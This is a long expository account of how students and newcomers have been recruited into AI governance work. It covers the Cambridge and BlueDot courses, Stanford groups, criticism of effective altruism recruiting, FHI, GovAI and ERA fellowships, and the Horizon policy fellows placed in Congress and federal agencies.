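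The second course started in 2021 as reading groups on AI safety, and the effective altruism group at Cambridge soon moved it online. Dewi Erwan ran it, and Richard Ngo wrote the curriculum. The organisers expected about 50 applications for the second round, in the summer of 2021, and received 268. They thought lockdowns might explain part of the demand. That round had around 150 participants and 25 facilitators.

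Most of the curriculum was technical, but for applicants who wanted to study governance, the organisers replaced the last three weeks with governance readings, which people from a wider range of academic backgrounds could follow. The organisers published a full governance curriculum that November. *AGI Safety Fundamentals curriculum and application* offered facilitators $1,000 for two to three hours a week over eight weeks, or roughly $40 to $60 an hour.

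Participants in the eleven-week governance course read and met in small groups for the first eight weeks, then did their own projects. The announcement, *AI Governance Course*, promised to bring people up to speed efficiently and tell them about relevant jobs, which its author thought newcomers had trouble finding out about. A later version took about five hours a week and had groups of around six with a facilitator. According to AI Safety Fundamentals' *AI Governance Course*, experts at Cambridge and GovAI helped design the curriculum.

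According to an annotated copy of the 2023 reading list, *AI Governance (Q3 2023 Cohort)*, participants read Allan Dafoe's 2018 research agenda and an essay by Katja Grace on slowing down AI near the end of the taught weeks. A paper on international institutions for advanced AI was optional. The eighth week was a 75-minute set of career readings, which covered strategy research, policy work in the United States and Europe, 80,000 Hours' advice on careers related to China, and the skills the field lacked. So for people who started with an introductory fellowship, governance became a definite career option at the end of their second course, several months after they first heard about AI.

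These readings came largely from the small group that had built the field, including GovAI's founder, 80,000 Hours and the course's own organisers, partly because few others had written on the subject. The organisers said openly on the EA Forum that the course focused on risks from future AI systems, so it did not suit students who wanted to work on privacy or automated decisions.

The Cambridge course outgrew the student group. Co-founder Jamie Bernardi recalls in *Jamie Bernardi since St John's* that the people who ran it founded a nonprofit, BlueDot Impact, in August 2022 with a seed grant from a philanthropic foundation. The same team had also run a course on alternative proteins. BlueDot reports 400 participants in its first AI safety course in 2022, 900 people trained in 2023 and 3,500 in 2024. It says more than 10,000 people have now taken its courses and that it has raised $71 million.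 The totals after 2022 include biosecurity and technical AI safety, and BlueDot does not give a separate figure for governance. It dates its expansion into governance to 2023, although the Cambridge team had taught the subject since 2021.

### Stanford

In 2018 two Stanford professors, Paul Edwards, who had studied nuclear war and climate change, and Steve Luby, an epidemiologist, started a class for first-year students on preventing human extinction. It covered pandemics, extreme climate change, nuclear winter and advanced AI. Edwards expected students to worry about surveillance, misinformation and autonomous weapons, but some were more concerned that AI might become as capable as people and destroy humanity. Open Philanthropy then gave the professors more than $1.5 million to start the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI), which supported student research and held an annual conference.

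Stanford also became a base for programmes that served people from elsewhere. Organisers from other universities came for residencies, and in CEA's survey of newer groups they tended to prefer these longer stays to CEA's own short retreats. Full-time Stanford students also started SERI MATS, later renamed MATS, which pairs newcomers with experienced AI safety researchers. It became one of the field's largest training programmes, though mainly for technical research.

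Gabriel Mukobi joined Stanford's effective altruism group because of his interest in animal welfare, and at first found it hard to believe that AI could wipe out humanity. By 2022, AI's progress had changed his mind. That summer he announced a separate group, Stanford AI Alignment, with a drawing of a tree in which a broad range of students were the soil and the group would "funnel" the most promising up through the trunk. He wrote that the group would protect its reputation by not approaching "unaligned AI professors". When he advertised its seminar by email, he didn't mention effective altruism or longtermism, and he offered free bubble tea to anyone who came to a half-hour introduction. Students could take the seminar for credit, and about 100 had completed the group's discussion courses by mid-2023.

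Nitasha Tiku of the Washington Post used Stanford as her main example in a July 2023 report. Its subtitle, reproduced on the movement's forum in *Washington Post article about EA university groups*, called effective altruism "a billionaire-backed movement" that was recruiting students "to fight killer AI". The Anchorage Daily News also ran the full text as *How elite schools like Stanford became fixated on the AI apocalypse* (2023).

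Tiku reported that Open Philanthropy had spent nearly half a billion dollars on a "pipeline of talent" to fight rogue AI, and that it paid undergraduate leaders as much as $80,000 a year. The half billion included money for think tanks, research, prizes and scholarships, while the organisers' fellowship came to less than $7 million in three years. The $80,000 was the top of the range for a full-time organiser, and most undergraduates worked part-time, though even the bottom of the range was unusual pay for running a student club.

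The critics she interviewed had different complaints. Timnit Gebru, who used to co-lead Google's work on AI ethics, said the movement had drawn attention away from existing harms, such as racist algorithms in mortgage lending. Edwards objected to how people in the movement checked one another's work. He said they revised their posts in response to comments on their own forums, and the academic world was "being cut out". Mike Levine, Open Philanthropy's spokesman, answered that present harms also deserved a robust response, and that the funder had chosen the theoretical risks partly because few others would take them seriously.

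The two professors came to different views. Luby seemed to find the arguments persuasive and rearranged his lessons to help students see the imminent risks. He said nobody had to "drink the EA Kool-Aid" to be concerned. Edwards still thought climate change was the bigger threat, but after ChatGPT came out he accepted that there should be room to think about AI safety. A postdoctoral fellow was due to teach alignment in the computer science department next, and Edwards stressed that it would be "a regular Stanford class".

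### Criticism from organisers and members

Banerjee's main complaint was that every highly engaged effective altruist he knew had settled on AI safety, apart from some who had arrived already committed to animal welfare or trained in biology. The movement told students to compare causes for themselves, but he doubted that many did. Members rewarded him socially for saying he was a longtermist who cared about AI, but when he later had doubts, he had to justify himself.

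He blamed the retreats in particular. He argued that students in an unfamiliar place are less likely to contradict the organisers, and that they have no time to look up counterarguments during five days of confident talk. He was also unhappy with his own work as president. After holding a retreat for new members from four universities, he felt he had failed because he had not convinced any of them to take effective altruism seriously, although he knew that was not supposed to be the goal.

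One of Banerjee's examples shows where the sorting could happen. At the end of a fellowship he facilitated, he asked the five participants to name the most pressing problem. Two said global health, one said climate change and two said AI safety, though neither of those two had a background in AI. He encouraged the two who chose AI to apply for conferences, workshops and advanced courses, but did not follow up with the other three. In a group that did this every term, the remaining members would agree more and more, even if the fellowship changed nobody's mind. Banerjee admitted that he probably overrated the influence of facilitators, and that people who became deeply involved had mostly held similar views beforehand.

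Other members had related concerns. In *Quadratic Reciprocity's Shortform*, a pseudonymous writer thought young people had strong incentives to network, go to Berkeley and attend retreats, which left them less time to sit down and learn things. In another discussion, a participant approved of groups using customer-relationship software to keep track of members, but wanted them to be open about it and ask people which opportunities interested them.

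William MacAskill, the co-founder of 80,000 Hours, replied to Banerjee and agreed with much of his criticism. He had himself felt social pressure to hold particular beliefs, including high estimates of the risk from AI. He could see why the problem might be worse in local groups, because new AI safety researchers are much easier to count than people who have thought deeply and reached their own conclusions. He also said that leading researchers were often less certain than the atmosphere in the groups suggested. He suggested giving AI safety a movement of its own, since he feared that it would otherwise end up "eating EA". One reader objected that people like them had come to AI safety through the principles of effective altruism and should not have to leave. The reader had also worked on rationality workshops that were as intense as the retreats, but said the staff there taught ways of thinking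 and never pushed a particular cause.

The leader of CEA's university groups team accepted some of the criticism and disputed the rest. She said CEA interviewed organisers and put counterarguments to them. It most often turned groups down because their organisers agreed with the ideas without understanding the main arguments around them. This is some evidence that CEA did not select for agreement alone, but it also suggests that many applicants agreed with the ideas before they understood them. She rejected Banerjee's claim that retreats worked mainly by disabling people's critical defences, and said they gave people rare time to think about large questions, though she thought people should have other communities to return to. She also said that a stipend had let her give up part-time jobs as a student, and that CEA had made its own stipends available only on request.

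CEA could not have known what most groups were doing. Around the time it started a support programme for new groups, it had the equivalent of about one and a half full-time staff for roughly 100 groups, and one staff member said they could not keep completely up to date on each. The published evidence about group culture is therefore mostly testimony from people who felt strongly enough to write. Nobody has compared what a large number of students believed before and after an introductory fellowship.

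### Separate AI safety groups

The funder had been interested in separate AI groups before Banerjee or MacAskill wrote. In 2022 Zabel argued that effective altruist philosophy was an odd way to recruit people to work on AI, because most people already think human extinction would be terrible, and anyone convinced by the evidence of danger would not need a course on charity first. She also thought paying organisers would look less strange in a club about AI, which people associate with the technology industry, than in one about using money well.

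CEA began helping AI safety groups because they asked for help. It hired Agustín Covarrubias in February 2024 to work on this, and that August he and Neav Topaz left to continue the work at an independent organisation, Kairos. CEA wanted to concentrate on groups devoted to effective altruism as a whole. Kairos's first independent round of mentoring took on 35 organisers from 31 groups.

In late 2024 Open Philanthropy announced that it would hand support for effective altruism groups back to CEA and stop paying undergraduates to organise groups of any kind. It would still cover expenses and pay graduate students for their time, at its later rates of $25 to $32 an hour in the United States. The staff called the decision on pay difficult because paid organisers contributed more. But undergraduates in other fields rarely earned money for such work, and the staff did not want students who were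 already explaining unusual ideas to have to defend their wages too.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the organisation behind the discussion site LessWrong, replied that a funder wastes money if it pays less than it thinks is effective in order to look frugal. Another commenter thought that looking frugal was part of being effective, because a group that asks students to be altruistic is less persuasive when its leaders are well paid. A third wanted an exception for students who needed the income, as Banerjee had also proposed. Without one, these students would find it harder to get experience that helped people into jobs in the movement.

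In July 2025 Open Philanthropy passed its funding of most AI safety groups to Kairos, which it thought could give organisers more active help. Kairos combined the funding with its mentoring in the Pathfinder Fellowship and said on the EA Forum that groups could expect about as much money as before. Each group starts with $500 and then agrees a budget with its mentor's help. Kairos reported 65 fellows at 51 universities in 11 countries in autumn 2025, and it recruited again for autumn 2026. Pathfinder now accepts organisers of AI policy groups as well as technical ones.

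Students at these universities can reach AI governance much sooner than Banerjee's friends did at Columbia. MIT AI Alignment's *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026) describes an eight-week reading group that includes AI policy. In 2025, Oxford's AI safety group, OAISI, offered a six-week fellowship in which students spent three weeks on the basics and then chose a technical or governance track. Participants no longer have to accept longtermism, or even hear about it, before they get to governance, but only students with some interest in AI are likely to apply.

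## Research fellowships at FHI and GovAI

Students who had finished a course on AI governance could follow the arguments but usually had no work that an employer could judge. Research fellowships gave newcomers six weeks to two years to write something and meet people who might later hire them. FHI opened its main programme in 2018. GovAI says it now takes more than 100 full-time fellows a year.

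### From Yale to Oxford

Ben Garfinkel was a founding member of Dafoe's group at Yale, the Global Politics of AI Research Group. He later became a research fellow at FHI and head of its AI governance team, according to his 2021 GovAI biography. Carrick Flynn, the Yale law graduate who had volunteered for office tasks, also joined the Oxford programme. Neither man came through a fellowship, because FHI had not yet started any.

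Sandberg names nine people in the photograph of the programme's launch, including Bostrom and Dafoe, and several of them soon wrote together. Baobao Zhang worked with Dafoe on the survey of AI experts. Flynn, Garfinkel, Dafoe, Jade Leung and two others wrote a 2020 paper on a "windfall clause", a mechanism for spreading the benefits of advanced AI widely instead of leaving them to private companies. The programme grew into FHI's largest team.

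Its departure from Oxford in 2021 led to a public argument about Dafoe's new employer. GovAI at first expected him to stay on as a co-leader while he worked at DeepMind. In the discussion of GovAI's *The Centre for the Governance of AI is becoming a nonprofit*, a reader pointed out that DeepMind belonged to Alphabet, Google's parent company, and that regulating AI could affect Alphabet's share price. The reader asked how a DeepMind employee could help to lead research on that subject. (The same reader later withdrew a claim that Alphabet had a duty to maximise its share price, but not the objection.)

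The GovAI member setting up the new body replied that most of its policy work so far had been cautious and had rarely judged whether there should be more or less regulation. People from industry, policy or academia would probably not hold a majority on the board, and anyone with a clear conflict of interest would stay out of the decision. GovAI published its conflict-of-interest rules after the relaunch. By then Garfinkel was acting director and Dafoe was president, an advisory role. Dafoe now directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, and GovAI still lists him as an affiliate.

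When it left the university, GovAI relaunched in the same Oxford building as FHI and the Centre for Effective Altruism.

### Two years at FHI

Owen Cotton-Barratt, the FHI researcher who led the Research Scholars Programme, used questions to attract applicants. In a blurb reproduced in *FHI Research Scholars Programme*, he asked whether AI or biotechnology was more likely to transform the world in the next two decades, whether the industrial revolution held lessons, and how the existence of intelligent aliens would affect us. He wrote that people who found such questions compelling might be interested in joining.

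The programme was small. The Future of Humanity Institute advertised around six salaried places for October 2018, six to ten for 2019, and about eight for spring 2021, in what it called the second cohort. If it filled every place, it hired about 20 to 24 people in all, and many of them did not work on AI governance.

Scholars were university employees. The Future of Humanity Institute's *Senior Research Scholar*, a job notice from early 2019, listed pay of £32,236 to £36,609 a year for people with research experience, on a two-year contract. Good Ventures reports two Open Philanthropy grants for hiring scholars, totalling £1,298,023. That would have covered the salaries of 17 scholars for two years at the top of the range, or fewer after pensions and other costs.

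The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) wanted its scholars to learn what it called macrostrategy, or working out which actions matter most for the long-term future. According to FHI's *Research Scholars Programme*, scholars decided how to spend most of their time during the two years. Four times a year they could take on a six-week project under a supervisor, and in the second year they chose a larger project lasting three to six months. Each scholar met a personal adviser every fortnight and reviewed progress every quarter with an advisory board of their choosing. FHI told people who already had a clear idea of their long-term work that they might do better to start on it immediately, for example in a doctorate.

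This freedom produced an odd mixture of work. FHI listed 15 pieces of research that scholars had helped to write, noting that the list was incomplete and partly illustrative. Three were mainly about AI governance: a paper on early warning signs of important changes in AI, a new way of classifying AI policy, and a guide to writing the social impact statements that NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, required for papers. Dafoe co-wrote the guide. The others included a study in *Science* of measures against COVID-19 in 41 countries, several papers on engineered diseases and some technical work on AI safety. Scholars also advised the Mexican government on its national AI strategy.

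Some of the scholars became recruiters by running or helping to run the Centre for Effective Altruism's summer research fellowship in 2019, a seminar series on AI ethics for Oxford's student AI society, and FHI's first summer fellowship in 2020. Someone could therefore go from newcomer on one programme to mentor on another within a year or two.

The summer fellowship was a much shorter trial. Live Forever Club's *Future of Humanity Institute launch its 2020 Summer Research Fellowship* (2020), a summary of the advertisement, lists six to twelve places and dates from 13 July to 21 August, just under six weeks. Applicants wrote a research proposal of 300 to 500 words. FHI offered a stipend and expected a research article or similar work on a question relevant to the long-term future.

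FHI also paid for doctorates. The University of Oxford's *Future of Humanity Institute Scholarship Programme* offered up to eight full scholarships to students starting in 2019–20, with an office at FHI and the chance to take part in the Research Scholars Programme.

These routes did not last. The philosophy faculty's hiring freeze began in 2020, and FHI told prospective scholars that it expected to reopen applications in 2021 but was less sure of the timing than in previous years, partly because of the pandemic. Sandberg writes that FHI lost its lead researchers and, especially, its junior ones because of the freeze, and describes "a gradual suffocation by Faculty bureaucracy". One administrator jokingly defined a unit, the Oxford, as the 308 emails it took to get a small grant into FHI's account after the funder and the university had both approved it. In late 2023 the faculty announced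 that it would not renew the remaining contracts, and FHI closed in April 2024. This account reflects FHI's side of its dispute with the faculty.

Recruitment into AI governance continued after FHI closed, because GovAI had already been independent for nearly three years and had its own fellowships. But the closure ended FHI's longer posts, in which people could spend two years on a university salary without first deciding whether to work on AI, pandemics or something else.

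### Three months at GovAI

GovAI had a fellowship while it was still part of the university. In its 2020 report, it said it expected to open applications for a Governance of AI Fellowship in spring 2021. The current version lasts three months and runs in winter and summer. The terms have changed each year and have become quite different from those of FHI's earlier programmes.

| Programme | Length | Pay | Place | Stages of selection |
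|---|---|---|---|---|
| FHI senior research scholar, 2019 | 2 years | £32,236–£36,609 a year | Oxford | Written proposal, analysis task, interview |
| FHI summer fellowship, 2020 | 6 weeks | Stipend | Oxford | Began with a short research proposal |
| GovAI summer fellowship, 2024 | 3 months | £9,000 | Oxford | Written submission, paid work test, interview |
| GovAI summer fellowship, 2025 | 3 months | £11,000 | London | Written submission, paid work test, interview |
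| GovAI summer fellowship, 2026 | 3 months | £12,000 | London | Written submission, automated assessment, paid work test, interview |

GovAI pays fellows £12,000 for three months, equivalent to £48,000 a year, which is well above what FHI paid a scholar in 2019. But fellows have to find another job or fellowship before the summer is over. GovAI also contributes to travel costs and provides lunch on weekdays. It can sponsor short visas, so people outside Britain can apply, though they have to be free to work in person for the whole period.

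Fellows choose their own topics. According to GovAI's *Summer Fellowship 2026, Research Track*, they spend two weeks exploring the field and then settle on a proposal with a supervisor from GovAI's staff or network. They meet the supervisor every week, and research managers help them decide what kind of publication would be most useful, such as a journal article, report, op-ed or blog post. Fellows also attend seminars, question sessions with experts and meetings where they comment on one another's drafts. GovAI encourages them to discuss their next job with its staff.

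According to GovAI's *Summer Fellowship 2024*, the director helped fellows settle their proposals. That would be hard to do now because the program has grown. In GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), Garfinkel reported that a record 74 people took part during 2025, with cohorts in both Washington and London for the first time. GovAI's own research team grew from 11 to 17 that year, so there were a little over four fellows across the year for each of the 17 researchers. Supervisors from outside GovAI must have taken on some of the fellows.

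A few fellows and other newcomers can stay longer as research scholars. GovAI welcomed 11 new scholars in 2025, which it called its largest group of year-long visitors, and gave more permanent posts to three former scholars. FHI used the same title, but GovAI's scholars work on GovAI's own subjects, such as the risks of the most advanced models and the effects of AI on the economy.

### What applicants had to show

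FHI openly sought people with a particular outlook for its Research Scholars Programme. It said the programme took exceptional people interested in research "from the perspective of securing a flourishing future for humanity". Ideal candidates would pay attention to long-term impact and to scope, meaning the size of a problem. FHI thought an intuitive feel for long-term outcomes would help the scholar and the rest of the cohort. Applicants could meet this standard without thinking AI was dangerous, and many scholars worked on pandemics. But someone who doubted that the distant future should guide present decisions would have had little reason to apply.

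In a 2016 notice, *The Future of Humanity Institute is hiring*, FHI said that experience with effective altruism or a network in fields related to existential risk might be an advantage for one post but was not essential.

FHI assessed applicants mainly on their ideas. In 2019 candidates for senior posts described three possible projects in no more than 1,200 words, explaining why each would be valuable, how they would carry it out and what worried them most about it. Longlisted candidates then spent two to four hours on a piece of analysis. For the 2020 round FHI also asked applicants to list questions they were curious about, ideally ones with definite answers they could imagine learning within months or years. It told applicants it would not hold them to their proposals. The exercise suited people who enjoyed inventing research questions, which was a large part of the scholars' work.

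The formal academic requirements were fairly loose. In its 2019 notice for senior posts, FHI required a master's degree in a technical field, but it counted economics, political science and analytic philosophy as technical. The following year, FHI called the technical requirement "soft" and said that historians and social scientists might fit well.

GovAI has judged applicants by the same four criteria in its calls for 2024, 2025 and 2026: quality of work, relevant expertise, judgement and "team fit". Quality of work includes clear and even-handed writing, and judgement means choosing well between research directions. Team fit covers openness to feedback, intellectual honesty, comfort in expressing uncertainty, and a serious interest in a career that contributes to AI governance. None of the four requires a view on when advanced AI will arrive or how dangerous it will be.

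GovAI changed how it described the people it was looking for. In 2021 it told the effective altruism movement that a nonprofit could support "the longtermist AI governance community". For 2024 it wanted people who were strongly considering careers on the "long-term implications" of AI. GovAI's *Summer Fellowship 2025* used "lasting implications" instead. By 2026 it was inviting people who wanted to help decision-makers through the transition to a world with advanced AI. Its list of useful backgrounds included history, sociology, philosophy and law in 2025. A year later GovAI replaced these with cybersecurity, biosecurity, China studies and risk management, though it said other expertise could also be relevant.

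A trade ministry official or an engineer who had never heard of longtermism could more easily see themselves as a suitable applicant when reading GovAI's 2026 call than when reading FHI's. That should widen the applicant pool, but published criteria can't show how staff mark the written submissions, and an assessor may think an argument is strong partly because it is familiar.

The newest stage of GovAI's selection process is an automated assessment of about 20 minutes, between the written submission and the paid work test. GovAI probably needed a quick way to shorten the list. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), which runs a similar fellowship, received 6,089 applications in 2025, up from 638 in 2024, according to its *2025 Annual Report* (2026). No organisation can read several thousand submissions with the care FHI could give to candidates for eight places. Paying for the work test makes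 it easier for people without savings to take part, but only those who pass the earlier stages reach it.

### From a project to a job

ERA is a research fellowship in Cambridge that grew out of the CERI programme. As of 2023, it ran for eight weeks each summer and took junior researchers interested in existential risk, according to its team's post on the EA Forum. It has since supported more than 200 fellows and has published a fairly detailed account of one fellow's career.

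Claire Dennis joined in 2023 after a master's degree in public affairs at Princeton, where she focused on climate change and AI policy. She had represented Princeton at the COP27 climate conference and held a policy fellowship at the Responsible AI Institute. According to ERA's *Alumni outcomes*, her project examined the UN's potential role in governing AI. She developed it into a report with collaborators from the Simon Institute and UN University, *Towards a UN Role in Governing Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models*. Foundation models are large, general-purpose systems that developers can adapt to many tasks.

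She then looked for work at the UN and in the US government while co-writing a paper on international frameworks for AI governance. She later became a research scholar at GovAI, where, according to ERA, she led the International Report on AI Safety. She then went to Microsoft to work on AI governance.

Dennis called the fellowship a turning point. It gave her time to write about a fast-changing subject, and it gave her a community of researchers who cared about that subject. She had already studied and worked on AI policy, so she might have entered the field without ERA, perhaps more slowly. Another fellow from the same year told ERA that they would very probably not have their current job without it. But ERA chose the twelve testimonials on its page, and they are unlikely to include people who left the field.

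ERA also names 27 alumni who work on reducing risks from advanced AI. Four of them are at GovAI, three at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and two at RAND. Gabriel Mukobi, who started the separate AI group at Stanford, is listed at the US AI Safety Institute, and one alumna works at Coefficient Giving. Such lists go out of date quickly, and on the same page Dennis appears at Microsoft in her profile but at GovAI in the list below it.

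GovAI has many more alumni but gives fewer details. It reports that former fellows and visitors have held posts in the US Senate, several US government departments, the UK AI Security Institute and the EU AI Office. Others have gone to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, to universities such as Yale and Oxford, and to think tanks ranging from the Tony Blair Institute to the conservative Heritage Foundation. In its 2024 call, GovAI also mentioned the AI Now Institute, best known for its work on the present harms of AI and the power of technology companies.

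These destinations are more varied than one would expect if fellows just moved from one effective altruist organisation to another. But GovAI doesn't report how many people went to each, so one person at Heritage would look the same as twenty at DeepMind. It also doesn't report how many alumni left the field. The list is therefore weak evidence of what the typical fellow went on to do. GovAI's *Winter Fellowship 2025 Wrap Up* also shows that some fellows were established professionals with careers to return to.

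### Too few places and too many researchers

In May 2023 one writer complained on the Effective Altruism Forum that the pipeline for newcomers to AI strategy and governance had never been strong and had become especially weak. Three organisations that had run summer research programmes, including the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative, were offering none that year. Vacancies were as scarce as ever, and Cambridge's governance course had not run for some time. The writer partly blamed shortages of money and mentors, but mainly thought that organisations did not make beginners a priority and that no one was responsible for noticing the problem.

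The complaint went a little too far, since ERA took governance researchers such as Dennis that same summer, but the replies support the general point. A member of BlueDot Impact, which had taken over the Cambridge course, said it would launch another round within a week, but that its staff were still working out what the pipeline was. Others recommended fellowships in Washington and a programme for European technology policy. Someone suggested asking OpenAI for $1 million to pay for ten researchers, and another reader strongly opposed depending on a company that was calling for regulation of its own industry. In 2023, people inside the movement were still trying to find out which courses and fellowships existed, though a reader could easily take them for parts of one plan.

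Many more fellowships had appeared by 2025, when Christopher Clay tried to find out where their alumni went. Clay had completed a selective programme for pre-university students and expected the next step to be fairly easy, but he then spent six months applying to fellowships without success. For *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* he compiled profiles of 647 current and former fellows from nine programmes in technical AI safety, governance and related work.

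He found that 139 of them, or 21.5%, had done at least one other fellowship. The table shows his figures for GovAI, ERA, Talos Network (which works on governance) and MATS (a mainly technical programme that began at Stanford).

| Fellowship | Alumni counted | Had done another fellowship before | Did another fellowship after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GovAI | 118 | 12.7% | 10.2% |
| ERA | 84 | 9.5% | 20.2% |
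| Talos Network | 62 | 17.7% | 19.4% |
| MATS | 218 | 15.1% | 6.9% |
| All nine programmes | 647 | 12.4% | 11.1% |

Clay thought it inefficient that more than a tenth of fellows went on to a second programme, because he had chosen programmes he believed could lead straight to a job. One reader saw nothing wrong with it. If a fellowship is a few months' pay and mentoring during a career change, some people will need six months instead of three. The ERA figures fit that explanation. ERA fellows were twice as likely as GovAI fellows to do another fellowship, and one former applicant described GovAI's programme as more senior. Thirteen people had moved directly between the two programmes.

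Seven out of eight people in the data had never done a fellowship before the one Clay was studying, so most had not worked their way up through a series of paid posts. They may have taken a reading course or belonged to a student group, but Clay did not count those.

His numbers are rough. Some of the 647 were still on a programme and had not had time to start another, and the 118 people from GovAI are only part of its alumni. He also counted nine moves between GovAI and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, but recorded only four of the institute's 12 alumni as having done any other fellowship. Either his list for the institute was incomplete or he counted the two things differently. In an earlier, quick estimate from the same data, he found that about 30 fellows, or 4.5%, worked at the leading AI companies outside their safety teams. He had judged by eye who counted as working in AI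 safety and called his results directional.

Clay's larger complaint was that the programmes mostly suited aspiring researchers. He knew of more than 20 full-time fellowships for people who wanted to work on AI safety or governance, but only three were for people who did not want to be researchers, and none of those three accepted more than 2% of applicants. Yet in a survey of 25 leaders in effective altruism, the skills they most wanted to recruit were leadership, policy expertise and media engagement.

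He described an applicant who would make an excellent lobbyist but is only a very good researcher, and so gets no fellowship. Because almost every advertised route leads through research, this person may conclude that nothing else is useful, or spend a year improving their second-best skill. Employers make the problem worse by also treating a fellowship as evidence that a candidate cares about the cause. A manager from an ordinary company has no equally familiar way to prove this, even after starting an AI safety group in their spare time.

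Clay based this on about 30 hours of work and conversations with people in the field, and admitted that there was very little data. Most of the people he spoke to agreed with him, but an experienced manager who had hired many people did not. The manager said he would usually prefer the former researcher for a management post, because he could teach a researcher to manage people but could not give a manager the technical understanding needed to set priorities. He had also hired several people with less evidence of commitment to the movement than either of Clay's imaginary candidates. Clay replied that this had changed his mind.

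The objection is strongest for technical teams and weaker in governance, where an organisation may need somebody who can brief a legislator or run a conference. FHI had at least accepted scholars who planned to go into policy or grant-making, if they were willing to do some research along the way.

GovAI has since opened a second route. Its *Summer Fellowship 2026, Applied Track* invited people from communications, operations, advocacy, fundraising and similar work, as GovAI said that some of the field's most in-demand roles were now in such work. Earlier fellows had organised an event, managed a policy project and planned the communications of a new AI safety organisation. Each applied fellow has a mentor, spends two weeks planning a project and ten weeks carrying it out, and does not need to produce any research. The pay is the same £12,000, and applicants go through the same four stages,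 including the automated assessment.

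## Funded fellowships in government and think tanks

Policy fellows spend between six months and two years on the staff of a congressional office, a federal agency or a think tank, whereas GovAI's fellows, including the group it now brings to Washington, mostly write about policy from outside. Open Philanthropy started a policy fellowship in 2021. A year later the people who ran it set up a separate nonprofit, the Horizon Institute for Public Service, and moved the programme there. Journalists at two publications have since looked into where Horizon's fellows work and who pays them.

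### A hiring problem at CSET

Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's co-founder and executive director, traces the idea to 2019, when he was helping to hire staff for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University. He had studied political science and spent a few months as a contractor at OpenAI. In The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023), he recalled that many people knew the technology well but had no policy experience, so it was often easier to hire policy people and teach them the basics of AI. He tried to advise the technical people, but there were few programmes he could send them to.

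Open Philanthropy knew Zwetsloot because it was CSET's main funder. According to Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, Open Philanthropy gave CSET $55 million ahead of its launch in 2019 and another $42 million in 2021. Zwetsloot had no nonprofit and had never run one, so Open Philanthropy agreed to incubate a fellowship on a trial basis. *Apply to the new Open Philanthropy Technology Policy Fellowship* announced the program in 2021, with an application deadline of 15 September. Its stated aim was to enlarge the community of people working at the intersection of American policy and Open Philanthropy's "longtermism-motivated work, especially in AI and biosecurity".

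In January 2022 the funder recommended $2,869,940 for the first 15 fellows, according to Open Philanthropy (2022). That is about $191,000 per fellow, including grants to some hosts and the cost of running the programme. Ten fellows went to think tanks and other nonprofits, among them the Brookings Institution, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and CSET itself. Three went to federal agencies and two to the Senate. Some fellows worked on pandemics and had little to do with AI.

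Some fellows already had experience. Lisa Einstein, who went to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, had studied computer science and international policy at Stanford and led a research team for H. R. McMaster, a retired general. According to her biography on Open Philanthropy's website, she had also taught physics in Guinea and danced professionally.

### From application to placement

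Applicants needed the right to work in the United States because the programme did not sponsor visas. They sent a CV, short answers about their motives, an essay of up to 500 words and, for think tanks, a writing sample. Staff said they would give more weight to soft skills than to knowledge. They could teach someone how congressional committees work in a few weeks, but they thought personality and communication skills were harder to change.

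For the 2023 placements, according to Open Philanthropy's *Technology Policy Fellowship*, successful applicants bound for agencies and think tanks trained part-time for ten weeks, at roughly seven to ten hours a week, and could keep their jobs or finish their degrees meanwhile. They learned how the government works and how to write for officials, and began to identify possible hosts. Those bound for Congress trained full-time in Washington for three weeks with a partner organisation.

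Next, candidates had to find a host. Staff introduced them to hiring managers, commented on their applications and coached them for interviews, but the host decided whom to take. Candidates had two months to find a place at an agency or think tank, or three weeks to find one in Congress. Anyone who didn't find a place left the programme, but all 15 people in the first cohort found one.

Salaries have risen since then. The 2027 figures come from Horizon's latest call for applications, which Binghamton University reproduced in *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career*.

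| Placements starting in | Junior fellow | Fellow | Senior fellow | Yearly allowance for health care or benefits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $70,000 | $105,000 | not offered | $15,000 |
| 2027 | $78,000 | $130,000 | $190,000 or more | $17,000 |

Zwetsloot said in 2023 that Horizon tried not to pay too much, because high salaries would attract people who would not later accept a government salary. Fellows' basic salary has since risen by 24%. The new senior grade is for people who typically have at least 12 years' experience, and Horizon expects them to lead projects and advise senior officials.

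### A law of 1970 and some older programmes

According to Politico, the arrangement relies on the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970, which lets nonprofits cover the salaries of fellows on Capitol Hill and in the federal government. Think tanks are private and need no such permission. The host office gets a full-time worker without paying the salary, and its own staff decide what the fellow does each day. In the first round, Open Philanthropy told applicants that it would pay some fellows directly, through a scholarship grant, and others through a think tank or partner organisation, depending mostly on what the host required.

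Congressional offices are eager to host fellows they don't have to pay. TechCongress, which places technologists in Congress, received seven offers for every fellow it selected in 2020. In 2019, 100 offices were interested in the 30 congressional fellows of the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), which sends scientists to Congress and federal agencies. Open Philanthropy cited both figures to reassure applicants that they would find a host.

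The programme copied much of what TechCongress and the AAAS did, including training, help with matching and events for each cohort. Unlike them, it offered placements in think tanks as well as government offices. When a prospective applicant asked in 2021 how its goals compared with those of the other two, programme staff said they were especially keen on people who shared the funder's focus on the long-term effects of a few technologies, above all AI and biotechnology.

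The programme also cited the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation's health policy fellowship as a precedent. In one respect it is a closer match, because there too a foundation pays for people to work on its own subject inside the government.

### Politico's investigation

Politico reported in October 2023 that Open Philanthropy, through Horizon, was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, was then holding forums on how to regulate AI. His three chief allies on AI legislation, Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, each had a Horizon fellow. So did Richard Blumenthal, who had proposed with Josh Hawley requiring companies to have a licence to work on advanced AI. Blumenthal's fellow had come to the Senate straight from OpenAI. Photographs from Schumer's closed forum that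 September showed at least two of the fellows in the room.

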